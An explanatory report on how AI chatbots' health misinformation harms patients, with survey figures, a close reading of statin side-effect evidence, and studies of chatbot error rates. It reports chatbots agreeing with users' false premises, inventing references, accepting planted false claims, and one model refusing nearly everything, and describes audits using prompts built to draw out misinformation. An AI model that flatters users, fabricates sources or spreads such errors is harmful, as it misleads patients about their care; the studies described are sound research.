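# Harm to Patients and Families from AI Health Misinformation: Measuring It and Reducing It

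## How a chatbot's wrong answer can harm a patient

A chatbot is an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Patients and their families now ask chatbots about symptoms, test results, medicines and side effects, and some of the answers are wrong. These wrong answers are health misinformation, meaning health claims that are false or misleading by the best available evidence. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, because a patient who stops a needed medicine runs the same risk whether the bad advice came from a fraudster or from a flaw in a program.

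The number of wrong answers a chatbot gives is different from the amount of harm they cause. Many wrong answers have no effect because the reader doubts them, forgets them or checks with a pharmacist. Others change what a person feels or does, and some of those damage a patient's health or take up hours of a clinician's time.

### Errors, adverse events and side effects

An error of commission is an answer that recommends or asserts something harmful, such as taking double the safe dose of a painkiller. An error of omission is an answer that leaves out something the person needed to know or do, such as calling an ambulance for crushing chest pain. Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true.

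Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her team studied 11,000 real health conversations between people and chatbots, covering 21 medical specialties. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes how the work drew attention to answers that are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they ignore the patient's situation. One user asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home. The chatbot correctly warned that only a professional should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. Users also build mistakes into their questions, such as when they ask for the next steps after diagnosing themselves, or for the dose of a drug that may be wrong for them. According to Agrawal, the models favor answers people will like, and people like agreement, so a false premise can go unchallenged.

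An adverse event is any unwanted symptom or medical event during a treatment, whatever its cause, while a side effect is an unwanted effect that the treatment causes. Suppose a thousand people take a new tablet for a year. Some of them would have headaches, colds and back pain even without it. These all count as adverse events, but if the tablet causes extra headaches, only those extra headaches are side effects. A chatbot that presents a list of adverse events as side effects is making a false claim, even though the records behind it are accurate, and a patient who already has a headache will find the claim easy to believe.

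### The chain from answer to harm

In an invented case, a man takes a statin, a drug that reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke by lowering cholesterol. His thighs ache, and he asks a chatbot whether the statin is the cause. The chatbot replies that it almost certainly is and that he should stop taking it. His daughter reads the answer and urges him to stop.

He may keep taking the tablets but now expect pain, and so feel more of it. This is the nocebo effect, a symptom or worsening caused by expecting harm from a treatment rather than by its active ingredient. He may stop taking the drug (discontinuation) and lose its protection. If he had asked before taking the first tablet, the same answer might have led to treatment refusal, declining a recommended treatment before it begins, for oneself or for someone in one's care. Or he may ring his doctor, who then uses an appointment, and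 perhaps a blood test, on a problem the answer created. One wrong answer can lead to all of these in turn.

Whichever way it goes, the same steps lie between the chatbot and the harm. Someone asks a question; the answer is wrong; the person believes it; the person then feels, does or declines something because of it; and health or clinicians' time is lost. Each step has its own probability, given that the one before it has happened, so the expected number of harms is a product:

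harms = questions × P(wrong answer) × P(belief, given a wrong answer) × P(reaction, given belief) × P(loss, given a reaction)

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 health questions and gets 10% of them wrong. If 40% of the people who receive those 1,000 wrong answers believe them, 400 people are misled. If one in ten of the 400 stops a medicine, and one in twenty of those 40 comes to lasting harm, two people are harmed. Counting wrong answers alone would have put the harm at 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate that is only as reliable as its worst-measured term, so a careful study of error rates does not help much if the probability of belief is a guess that could be off by a factor of five.

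The formula simplifies real cases. Its probabilities are not independent, since a leading question may make a wrong answer more likely and the person readier to accept it. The person who reacts may not be the one who asked, as with the daughter. A wrong answer can also take up clinicians' time even if it is only half believed, because a patient who rings the surgery to check protects himself but uses an appointment slot. The harm from the chatbot is only the harm beyond what would have happened without it, and the man might have found the same bad advice through a search engine.

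### Who asks, and about what

The number of questions, the first term in the product, has the best evidence, nearly all of it from American polls. The poll with the most detail on medicines comes from the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a joint project of a nonprofit health group and the polling company. It surveyed more than 5,500 US adults from October to December 2025 and found that 25% had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts that at over 66 million people.

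Among recent users, those who had asked AI about health within the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms, 46% about medication side effects and 38% about a diagnosis or condition. One person who asks about side effects is Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan interviewed for *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026). When her weight-loss injections seem to give her a symptom, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor. More often, people use the tools alongside a doctor. Of the recent users, 59% did their own research before a visit and 56% did so after one.

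West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, Gallup's own table of results, shows that 18% of respondents, apparently of all adults, asked about side effects in a month. Taking 46% of the 25% gives only about one adult in nine, which is probably too low. The 18% and the 46% are consistent only if recent users make up about four adults in ten. Another of the survey's pages, West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, supports that larger share, since 2,407 people, or 43% of the sample, answered its question. The most likely reason for the difference is that the monthly questions included topics such as diet and exercise, which many people would not call healthcare advice. On West Health's population figures, 18% is roughly 48 million adults a month. That estimate is quite uncertain, because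 YouGov has a lower figure for the same topic, about 12% over three months.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. Older people take most long-term medicines, so the relative who looks up a drug may often be younger than the patient taking it. The age gap in chatbot use may be narrowing. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest recent increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users.

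### What the surveys show about belief

Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 33% trusted the information to be accurate, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found much more trust in its February and March poll of 1,343 adults, in which 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Part of the gap is probably because Gallup offered a neutral option, which many lukewarm users chose.

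Neither figure gives the probability of belief that the chain needs. A person who distrusts chatbots in general can still accept one fluent answer about an aching leg. Weak trust also does not seem to stop people from acting, since 14% of recent users skipped a visit because of AI advice. Confidence is a poor guide too. In a second poll of 2,480 adults, in May, KFF (2026) found that 44% were not confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Among those who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident they could, but KFF did not test whether they were right.

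Gallup also asked whether an AI tool had ever recommended something that the user "thought was unsafe", and 11% said yes. This is the share of users who believed they had received unsafe advice, which may differ from the share of answers that were unsafe. Users who noticed the danger were also less likely to follow the advice, so unsafe answers that went unnoticed are more worrying. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* reports that another 20% were not sure whether they had received unsafe advice, which suggests that laypeople find this hard to judge.

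### Why the surveys disagree

In KFF's March poll, 32% of adults said they had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year, compared with 25% in Gallup's poll. Estimates from other polls range from 22%, in a Pew Research Center survey cited in CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, to 52%, in Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools*.

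| Survey | When | Adults asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | June 2025 | 490 | At least once in the past year | 52% |
| Pew, as reported by CIDRAP | October 2025 | Over 5,000 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health and Gallup | October–December 2025 | 5,660 | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 | Any use in the past year | 32% |
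| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for at least one of eight listed reasons | 34% |

Some of the difference between the surveys reflects real growth in use. KFF's monthly figure was 17% in June 2024. Much of the rest comes from how the surveys asked their questions. Verasight's figure includes the 21% of respondents who chose "once or twice" in the past year; without them it falls to 31%, in line with the others. Kikuchi and colleagues read people a list of reasons, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor, which reminds people of occasions they would otherwise forget. Wording can change the results substantially. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional, far more than the share KFF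 found using AI for health at all.

People also disagree about what counts as an AI tool. In the Gallup survey, 55% of recent users had used the AI summaries that now appear above web search results, and 61% had used a general chatbot. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and many of them will have read an AI-written summary without thinking of it as AI. A fair working estimate is that between a quarter and a third of US adults deliberately ask a chatbot about their health, but the number who read AI-written health answers must be higher.

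### What patients gain

The same surveys also record benefits, and an estimate of harm that ignored them would mislead anyone deciding whether to restrict these tools. The clearest benefit is access. Among recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey, 42% said they used AI because they wanted help outside normal business hours, 16% because they could not reach a doctor or other provider, and 14% because they could not pay for a visit. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 a year, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

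Plain language is another benefit of chatbots. Pew Research Center found that 41% of people who get health information from chatbots find it extremely or very easy to understand, about the same as for major health websites (42%). This helps most when a patient has a document and nobody to explain it. In KFF's March poll, 28% of users said a major reason they used a chatbot was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider.

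In the Gallup survey, 46% said that AI had made them more confident when talking with a provider or asking questions. Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, told Swenson and Sanders that he welcomes patients who arrive with better questions after using AI for research. Fewer respondents said AI had helped them catch a health problem earlier (22%) or avoid an unnecessary test or procedure (19%). Like the 11% figure for unsafe advice, these results reflect users' own impressions, and a patient who skipped a test seldom knows whether it was unnecessary.

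People who would gain the most from easy access to AI health advice are often the least likely to have its errors caught. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among users under 30, 38% had turned to AI largely because they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. About one in five of all adults under 30 had taken physical health advice from AI in the past year without following up with a doctor, roughly twice the share among older adults.

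## Deciding whether a side-effect claim is false

Counting a chatbot's wrong answers requires deciding which answers are wrong. Side-effect claims are hard to judge because many adverse events would have happened without the medicine.

In the earlier example, a chatbot told a man with aching thighs that his statin was almost certainly the cause. That answer contains three claims: that statins can cause muscle pain, that they often do, and that his statin caused his pain. Only the first is right. A reviewer who checks only whether muscle pain is a known side effect of statins would pass the whole answer.

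The reviewer can check a claim against the product label, the reports of suspected side effects that regulators collect, or double-blind trials, but each of these sources can be misleading.

### Product labels

A product label, the official information that comes with a medicine, lists the medicine's possible undesirable effects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a meta-analysis on statin side effects*, Stephen Evans, an emeritus professor who studies drug safety, describes how that list grows. The trials that companies run to win approval typically include fewer than 1,500 patients, too few to detect rare effects. Once thousands or millions of people take the drug, companies and regulators see new adverse events in individual reports and in studies that are usually not randomised. They tend to add these events to the label as a precaution, even when the evidence is weak.

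Ian Douglas, another specialist in the same collection, says it is "incredibly rare" for a side effect to be removed from a label, even after good contrary evidence appears. Labels also rarely give the source of the evidence for a listed side effect, so a reader can't tell whether trials have confirmed it or it rests on a few case reports.

In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration added wording about rare forgetfulness and memory loss to statin labels. The wording was based on anecdotal reports from after the drugs went on sale, according to Halpern (2026) in *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory*. In blinded trials, about 0.2% of people on a statin reported memory problems or other cognitive impairment, the same as for people on placebo (an inert tablet), according to HealthDay's *Statin drugs are safer than warnings suggest evidence shows*.

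Labels can also understate a harm. In October the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that leaflets for certain antidepressants will name sexual dysfunction that can continue after a patient stops the drug. Antidepressant leaflets will also carry a boxed warning pointing readers to the information on suicidal thoughts. Patients and families had raised concerns about how the leaflets communicated both risks. A chatbot that summarised an older leaflet could easily understate them.

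### Reports to regulators

Patients and clinicians who suspect a side effect can report it to the regulator, in the UK through the Yellow Card scheme. These spontaneous reports are good for revealing unusual events, and they sometimes record whether a symptom came back when the patient restarted the drug. But *Atorvastatin Safety Reappraised*, a review of one statin, points out that they cannot show how often an effect occurs or whether the drug caused it. Nobody knows what share of cases people report, and there is no matching group of non-users for comparison.

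Coincidence alone can produce a large number of reports. If 0.2% of people have memory problems while taking an inert tablet, about 2,000 of every million statin users would have them even if the drug had no effect on memory. A chatbot that mentioned hundreds of reports of memory loss on statins might be accurate, and most readers would still draw the wrong conclusion.

People who trust patients' reports of side effects usually point to timing. Beatrice Golomb, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Diego, told MedShadow in *Are Statin Side Effects Overstated?* that her patients' cognitive symptoms began while they were taking statins and went away when they stopped. That is a good reason to investigate, but people tend to stop a drug when a symptom is at its worst, and many symptoms would have eased anyway. Stopping also ends the expectation of harm, and only a specially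 designed trial can separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the drug.

### Double-blind trials

In a double-blind trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff who record symptoms know who got which. Both groups have similar background aches and worries about side effects. If one group reports a symptom clearly more often, the drug is the likely reason.

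Reith, Blackwell and colleagues tested whether statins cause the side effects listed on their labels in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (*Lancet*, February 2026). They belong to the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools individual patient records from large statin trials for meta-analysis. The team collected the undesirable effects listed on the labels of five statins, set aside muscle symptoms and diabetes because earlier work had covered them, and merged the rest into 66 outcomes. They compared how often each outcome occurred in the statin and placebo groups of 19 trials, which had 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years.

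If 66 outcomes are tested at the usual 5% threshold, about three will differ "significantly" between the groups by chance, even if statins affect none of them. The team therefore used a stricter method, which aims to keep such false alarms to 5% of the positive findings, and four outcomes passed. The table gives their rates per 10,000 people a year and adds diabetes, using figures from *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia* (Reith, Preiss and colleagues, 2024).

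| Outcome | On statin | On placebo | Relative increase | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal transaminases (liver enzymes) | 30 | 22 | 41% | 9 |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 25 | 20 | 26% | 5 |
| Changes in the urine, mainly protein | 21 | 18 | 18% | 3 |
| Swelling (oedema) | 138 | 131 | 7% | 7 |
| New diabetes, low or moderate dose | 130 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| New diabetes, high dose | 480 | 350 | 36% | 127 |

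*The extra cases come from unrounded rates, so they do not always match the difference between the columns.*

The liver findings are the firmest of the four because more intensive treatment produced more abnormal test results, but the trials showed no reliable excess of hepatitis, jaundice or liver failure. More intensive treatment did not reliably increase swelling or urine changes, so statins may not cause either. The trials also showed no reliable excess of the other 62 outcomes, including memory loss, depression, disturbed sleep and sexual dysfunction.

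Second-hand accounts of the study need checking too. One cardiologist in the Science Media Centre's collection lists muscle discomfort and diabetes among the four, although neither was one of the 66.

### The man with aching thighs

The same 19 trials supply the evidence on muscle pain, in Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*. Over about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of people on placebo. Nearly all of the excess came in the first year, when the rate in the statin group was 1.07 times the rate in the placebo group, or about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people. That ratio gives the share of the statin group's reports that the statin caused:

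share caused by the drug = (rate ratio − 1) ÷ rate ratio = 0.07 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1 in 15

If the man is in his first year on a moderate dose, the chance that the statin caused his symptom is about 7%. On an intensive dose it is about 10%, and after a year on a moderate dose it is close to zero. The chatbot's answer was almost certainly a misattribution, blaming a treatment for a symptom that has another cause.

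A statin is, however, the more likely cause when someone taking it develops myopathy, a rare and serious form of muscle damage. The first-year rate ratio was 3.04, so by the same formula the statin caused about two-thirds of the cases in people taking it. Over the full trials, staff recorded myopathy in 0.08% of people on a statin and 0.04% of people on placebo. A good answer would tell the man that the tablet is probably not the cause and explain which muscle symptoms need a prompt blood test.

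### Why an accurate copy of a label can mislead

A chatbot can copy a statin label accurately and still mislead readers. If it presents the whole list as "side effects of statins", it makes a claim that trials don't support for most of the entries. It also lists memory loss alongside abnormal liver tests without showing that the evidence for the two is very different. A study that measures chatbot error rates against labels will miss this kind of error, because its reviewers will mark the answer correct. A better answer separates the effects that trials have confirmed from those that people have only reported, and says how common each one is.

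### Relative and absolute risk

An absolute risk is how often something happens, such as 22 cases per 10,000 people a year. A relative risk compares two such rates. Someone who has only the relative figure can't tell how many people a drug harms, because that also depends on the baseline, the rate without the drug:

extra cases ≈ baseline rate × relative increase

For abnormal transaminases this is 22 × 0.41, or about nine extra cases per 10,000 people a year. The 41% increase is about six times the 7% increase in swelling, but the numbers of extra people affected are similar because swelling is much more common to begin with.

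Claims about diabetes are harder to judge. "High-dose statins raise the risk of diabetes by 36%" is true, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline might think that a third of users become diabetic. In the trials, an extra 1.27% of participants were diagnosed each year. That figure depends on how often doctors test. In the high-dose trials, 72% of participants who began without diabetes later had a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over months, compared with 3% in the lower-dose trials. More testing finds more diabetes in both groups in a trial. If the baseline were 120 cases per 10,000 people a year, as in the lower-dose trials, a 36% increase would mean about 43 extra diagnoses instead of 127.

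An answer about risk is also misleading if it leaves out the benefit. Reith and colleagues estimate that taking an effective dose for five years, such as 40 mg of atorvastatin, prevents heart attacks, strokes and similar events in about 1,000 of every 10,000 people who already have vascular disease, and in about 500 of every 10,000 who are at increased risk but have not yet had such an event. The diabetes figures for high doses imply very roughly 200 to 600 extra diagnoses per 10,000 people over the same period. For people without vascular disease, that is similar to the number in whom the drug prevents these events, but the outcomes are not equally serious. Most of the new diagnoses were in people whose blood sugar was already close to the diagnostic threshold. The estimate of prevented events already allows for any damage that the higher blood sugar does to the heart and arteries.

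### Five kinds of false claim

Most false or misleading claims about side effects fit one of five types. The examples all concern statins.

| Type of error | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented effect | "Statins cause cancer." | Large trials have found no detectable effect on cancer. |
| Real effect with inflated frequency | "A fifth of people get muscle pain from statins." | Statins cause muscle symptoms in about 1% of people, mostly in the first year. |
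| Listed effect without evidence of causation | "Memory loss is a side effect of statins." | People on placebo report it just as often. |
| True risk without its baseline or the benefit | "High-dose statins raise your risk of diabetes by 36%." | About one extra diagnosis per 100 people a year with frequent testing, and far fewer heart attacks and strokes. |
| Real danger left out | "Muscle pain on a statin is harmless, so carry on." | It usually has another cause, but myopathy is dangerous and needs prompt attention. |

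One answer can contain several of these errors. When an answer states a true risk without its baseline, the error can be as hard to notice as an omission. The right category can also change with new evidence. Before February 2026, a reviewer had much weaker grounds for marking down an answer that listed depression as a side effect of statins. A verdict on a chatbot's answer should therefore record the date of the evidence behind it.

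### Objections to the trials

Critics doubt that the trial results apply to everyone who takes a statin. Héctor Bueno, a cardiologist in Madrid, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed* (2026) that such trials typically exclude older people with several illnesses and include too few women and minorities. They also provide little information about interactions between drugs. The participants' average age was 63, and 28% were women. Maradia (2026), in *New Statin-Safety Reassurance*, raises the untested hypothesis that South Asian patients respond differently, since regulators already cap the doses of two statins for Asian patients. The trialists reply that the relative increase in muscle symptoms was similar in trials that recruited only people with diabetes, heart failure or kidney failure. This answers the concern about serious illness fairly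 well, but it answers the concern about frail, very old patients who take many medicines less well.

A second objection concerns run-in periods, in which some trials gave volunteers the statin or a placebo before the trial proper. People who tolerated it badly could drop out at that stage. Ritu Goel, a psychiatrist who advises MedShadow, says the findings therefore apply best to people who can already tolerate statins. Reith and colleagues checked this for muscle symptoms and found similar first-year results whether a trial had used a statin run-in, a placebo run-in or none. They add that most of the trials finished recruiting before statins were in common use, so few volunteers can have known beforehand that they tolerated the drugs badly. The trialists have not reported the same check for the 66 other outcomes.

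The trials may also have asked about symptoms too loosely. In the first year, the share of participants reporting muscle pain or weakness ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, depending largely on how actively staff asked. Loose questions pick up many pains unrelated to the drug, which pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose a drug gives ten extra people in every 1,000 muscle pain. The ratio is 1.20 if 50 would have reported pain anyway, but only 1.02 if 500 would have. The trialists found no sign that the ratio depended on the reporting rate, though they say they can't fully explain why. Absolute figures avoid this problem because the excess is ten people in both cases, but that excess is harder to tell from chance when many others report pain.

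The comparison is also diluted because the trialists counted people in their randomly assigned groups even if they later stopped taking their tablets. Douglas warns that this can understate side effects. In the one trial with suitable records, people with muscle pain kept taking their tablets about as consistently as people without it, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

Rita Redberg, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that drug companies funded the trials and that outsiders can't examine the data. Christina Reith, the lead author, replied that industry did not fund the meta-analysis itself. The complaint about access is fair, since independent researchers cannot check how the team grouped and coded symptoms. But the same records showed that statins cause muscle symptoms, diabetes and abnormal liver tests, which makes large-scale concealment of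 harms unlikely.

### Dismissing a real side effect

A chatbot that wrongly tells a patient that a drug can't be causing a symptom has also given health misinformation. This mistake is easy to make with the trial results because "no significant excess" sounds like "no effect". Rovetta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statin-related side effects* that headlines about the label study confused the two. In the muscle analysis, the rate ratio for limb pain was 1.00, with a plausible range from 0.92 to 1.09, which leaves room for only a small increase. For muscle fatigue or weakness, it was 1.10, with a range from 0.92 to 1.31, so a substantial increase remains possible. Neither result is significant, but only the limb pain result can fairly be summarized as "the trials found little or no effect".

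Claims about rare effects are even harder to judge. For an event that affects 1% of people a year, the label study had about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% relative increase, before the correction for multiple tests lowered that chance. It had much less power for effects that occur in fewer than one in 10,000 users, where most of the evidence comes from case reports. Douglas would not call the trials conclusive for those effects.

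Rovetta and colleagues also argue that missed harms fall on patients, while false alarms mainly create extra work for researchers and regulators. They are right about missed harms, since a woman with myopathy who reads that statins don't cause muscle trouble may keep taking the tablets that are damaging her muscles. Maradia makes a similar point about doctors, warning that blanket reassurance could leave patients poorly informed about myopathy and diabetes. But the claim about false alarms does not hold for chatbots, because a patient who stops a needed drug over a false alarm is harmed himself.

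Reviewers therefore need "unproven" as a possible verdict, alongside "true" and "false". They will need it often because, as Evans points out, most treatments have far less trial evidence than statins. Even for statins, the verdict depends on exactly what the chatbot claimed. The trials contradict the claim that statins commonly cause memory loss, but it is unproven that statins never cause it in anyone.

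## Measuring how often chatbots give harmful answers

Once reviewers can judge a single claim, they can ask a chatbot many questions and count the bad answers. Dividing that count by the number of answers gives an error rate. This rate estimates the probability that an answer is wrong, which is the second term in the chain from question to harm. Published rates range from about 3% to about 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers ran their tests, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

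### How researchers arrive at an error rate

An error rate depends on who writes the questions, who rates the answers, what counts as a bad answer and which version of the chatbot the researchers test.

Questions differ in how much information they give the chatbot. A medical licensing exam question includes the patient's age, history, examination findings and test results, and has one right answer. A patient may type only "How do I get rid of my headache?", and the chatbot then has to find out what the patient left out to give a good reply.

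Small groups of doctors usually rate the answers. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models. In 51 studies, the only raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 47 studies had five or fewer raters. The weakness researchers admitted most often was their raters' subjectivity. Most of the studies measured accuracy, and only 12 assessed whether an answer could harm someone.

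An unsafe answer is one that reviewers judge could harm someone who followed it. The rate of unsafe answers measures potential harm, because nobody in these tests follows the advice. It also depends on how much potential harm counts as unsafe. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), nine physicians scored 212 answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. The team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, which gave a rate of 33%. Counting every score above 0 would have given 74%.

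The model version matters because developers replace their models every few months, sometimes in the middle of a test. Researchers cannot always find out which model is answering. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* follows a reporting guideline for chatbot tests, but it does not identify the model Copilot was running because Copilot did not show it.

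### Questions that patients ask

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports the test whose questions are closest to what patients type. The team compiled HealthAdvice, a set of 222 questions that ask for advice. A Google collection of common health searches supplied 91 of them, and the team gathered the other 131 from a search engine in the same way, to cover children's and women's health. In late 2024 the team entered each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which produced 888 answers. Fifteen physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Each question went to one physician, who rated all four answers.

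The physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified doctor in the field would write. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, compared with 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They called an answer unsafe if a patient could be harmed when the patient or a caregiver acted on any part of it. Claude had the lowest unsafe rate at 5.0%, while Llama had 13.1% and GPT-4o 13.5%. Each chatbot gave only 222 answers, so allowing for chance alone, Claude's unsafe rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9% and GPT-4o's from about 10% to 19%.

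The most common fault was failing to ask the questions a doctor would. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o assumed the object was a penny without checking that it wasn't a button battery, which looks similar and needs emergency removal. GPT-4o also suggested water for a constipated baby, which can be lethal for a young infant. Llama suggested using tweezers to get playdough out of a child's ear. Many of the worst examples concern children.

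All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four gave problematic answers to nine. For the other 133, whether a patient got an acceptable answer depended on which chatbot they used.

Only one physician rated each question, so it is unclear how much the rates depend on whether the raters were strict or lenient. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician judged all four answers to each question. The test also allowed no second message, which probably makes the chatbots' failure to ask questions look more serious than it is, since real users can add details later. Doctors did not answer the same questions, so how the chatbots' rates compare with theirs is unknown. Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots.

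Mingole and colleagues found a much higher rate of harmful answers because their questions came from a competition at an American university. The 34 students and staff who took part submitted real or imagined health problems, and the organisers offered $1,000 for the entries that physicians rated most harmful, so some participants had a reason to look for bad answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also produced about two-thirds of the answers. Physicians rated GPT-4o's answers harmful less often, at 19%, but only 26 answers came from that model.

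Newer models may do better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity, but only on one wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading. None met the criterion for potentially harmful advice, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and advice about a wrist can hurt someone in fewer ways than advice about a newborn.

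### Prompts designed to draw out misinformation

Some researchers deliberately try to make chatbots give harmful answers. The best-known recent example is an audit in *BMJ Open*, led from the University of California, Los Angeles. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarised it in April 2026. In February 2025, the team gave Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten prompts each on five subjects, for a total of 250 answers. They based the prompts on common health questions and myths, and worded them to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The team rated 30% of answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

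The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This may be because models have a lot of official guidance on vaccines and cancer to learn from, while much of the writing about diets and stem cell treatments is promotional. This ranking is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about people refusing vaccines.

The team acknowledge that hostile prompts may have made the problem look worse than it is, since most patients are not trying to get a wrong answer from the chatbot. But the audit also included closed questions, often with a single correct answer, which were easier and so lowered the overall rate. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, and patients asking for advice tend to ask open questions.

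BMJ Group's count of 29 highly problematic answers among Grok's 50 probably includes answers that the audit rated only somewhat problematic. Otherwise, Grok would account for more than half of all highly problematic answers in the audit, even though the five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality.

Readers also could not easily check what they were told, because no chatbot in the audit produced a fully accurate list of references. The problem has continued in newer models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's references and between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek's were invented. Claude avoided some of this problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

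Users can also bring misinformation into a conversation themselves, by pasting in a letter or repeating a rumour. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how often 20 models accept such claims. They gave the models health myths from Reddit, 300 invented cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk.

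The models accepted false claims in roughly 32% of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate depended heavily on the source of the claim, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* puts it at 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit myths. The rate varied just as much by model. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. One medical model accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

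These rates measure how well a chatbot catches a mistake already in the text it is given. They don't show how often a patient would receive a false claim, because the researchers put one into every text. Real users may get less protection than the figures imply, because the basic prompt asked the models to look for incorrect information, as *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* explains. A daughter who pastes in her father's discharge letter is more likely to ask what it means.

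### What chatbots leave out

Omissions are hard to count because a reviewer first has to decide what the answer should have contained. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that specifies this in advance for every case. Its July 2026 version has 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers altered details to protect patients' privacy. They also made ten variants of each case, for another 1,000 cases, by changing facts that specialists agreed should not affect the advice.

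For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians independently scored each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a good answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. Scores of 1 and 9 mark potential for severe harm, and the team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed. A language model then compared each answer with the list. Its judgments matched those of physicians about as closely as physicians' judgments matched each other.

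Advice from 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the clinical tools at the lower end. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system they tested reduced that potential by about a third, and the best by more than nine-tenths. The comparison with doing nothing matters most for people who would otherwise get no care. For people who would have seen a doctor, a system's advice should be compared with the doctor's.

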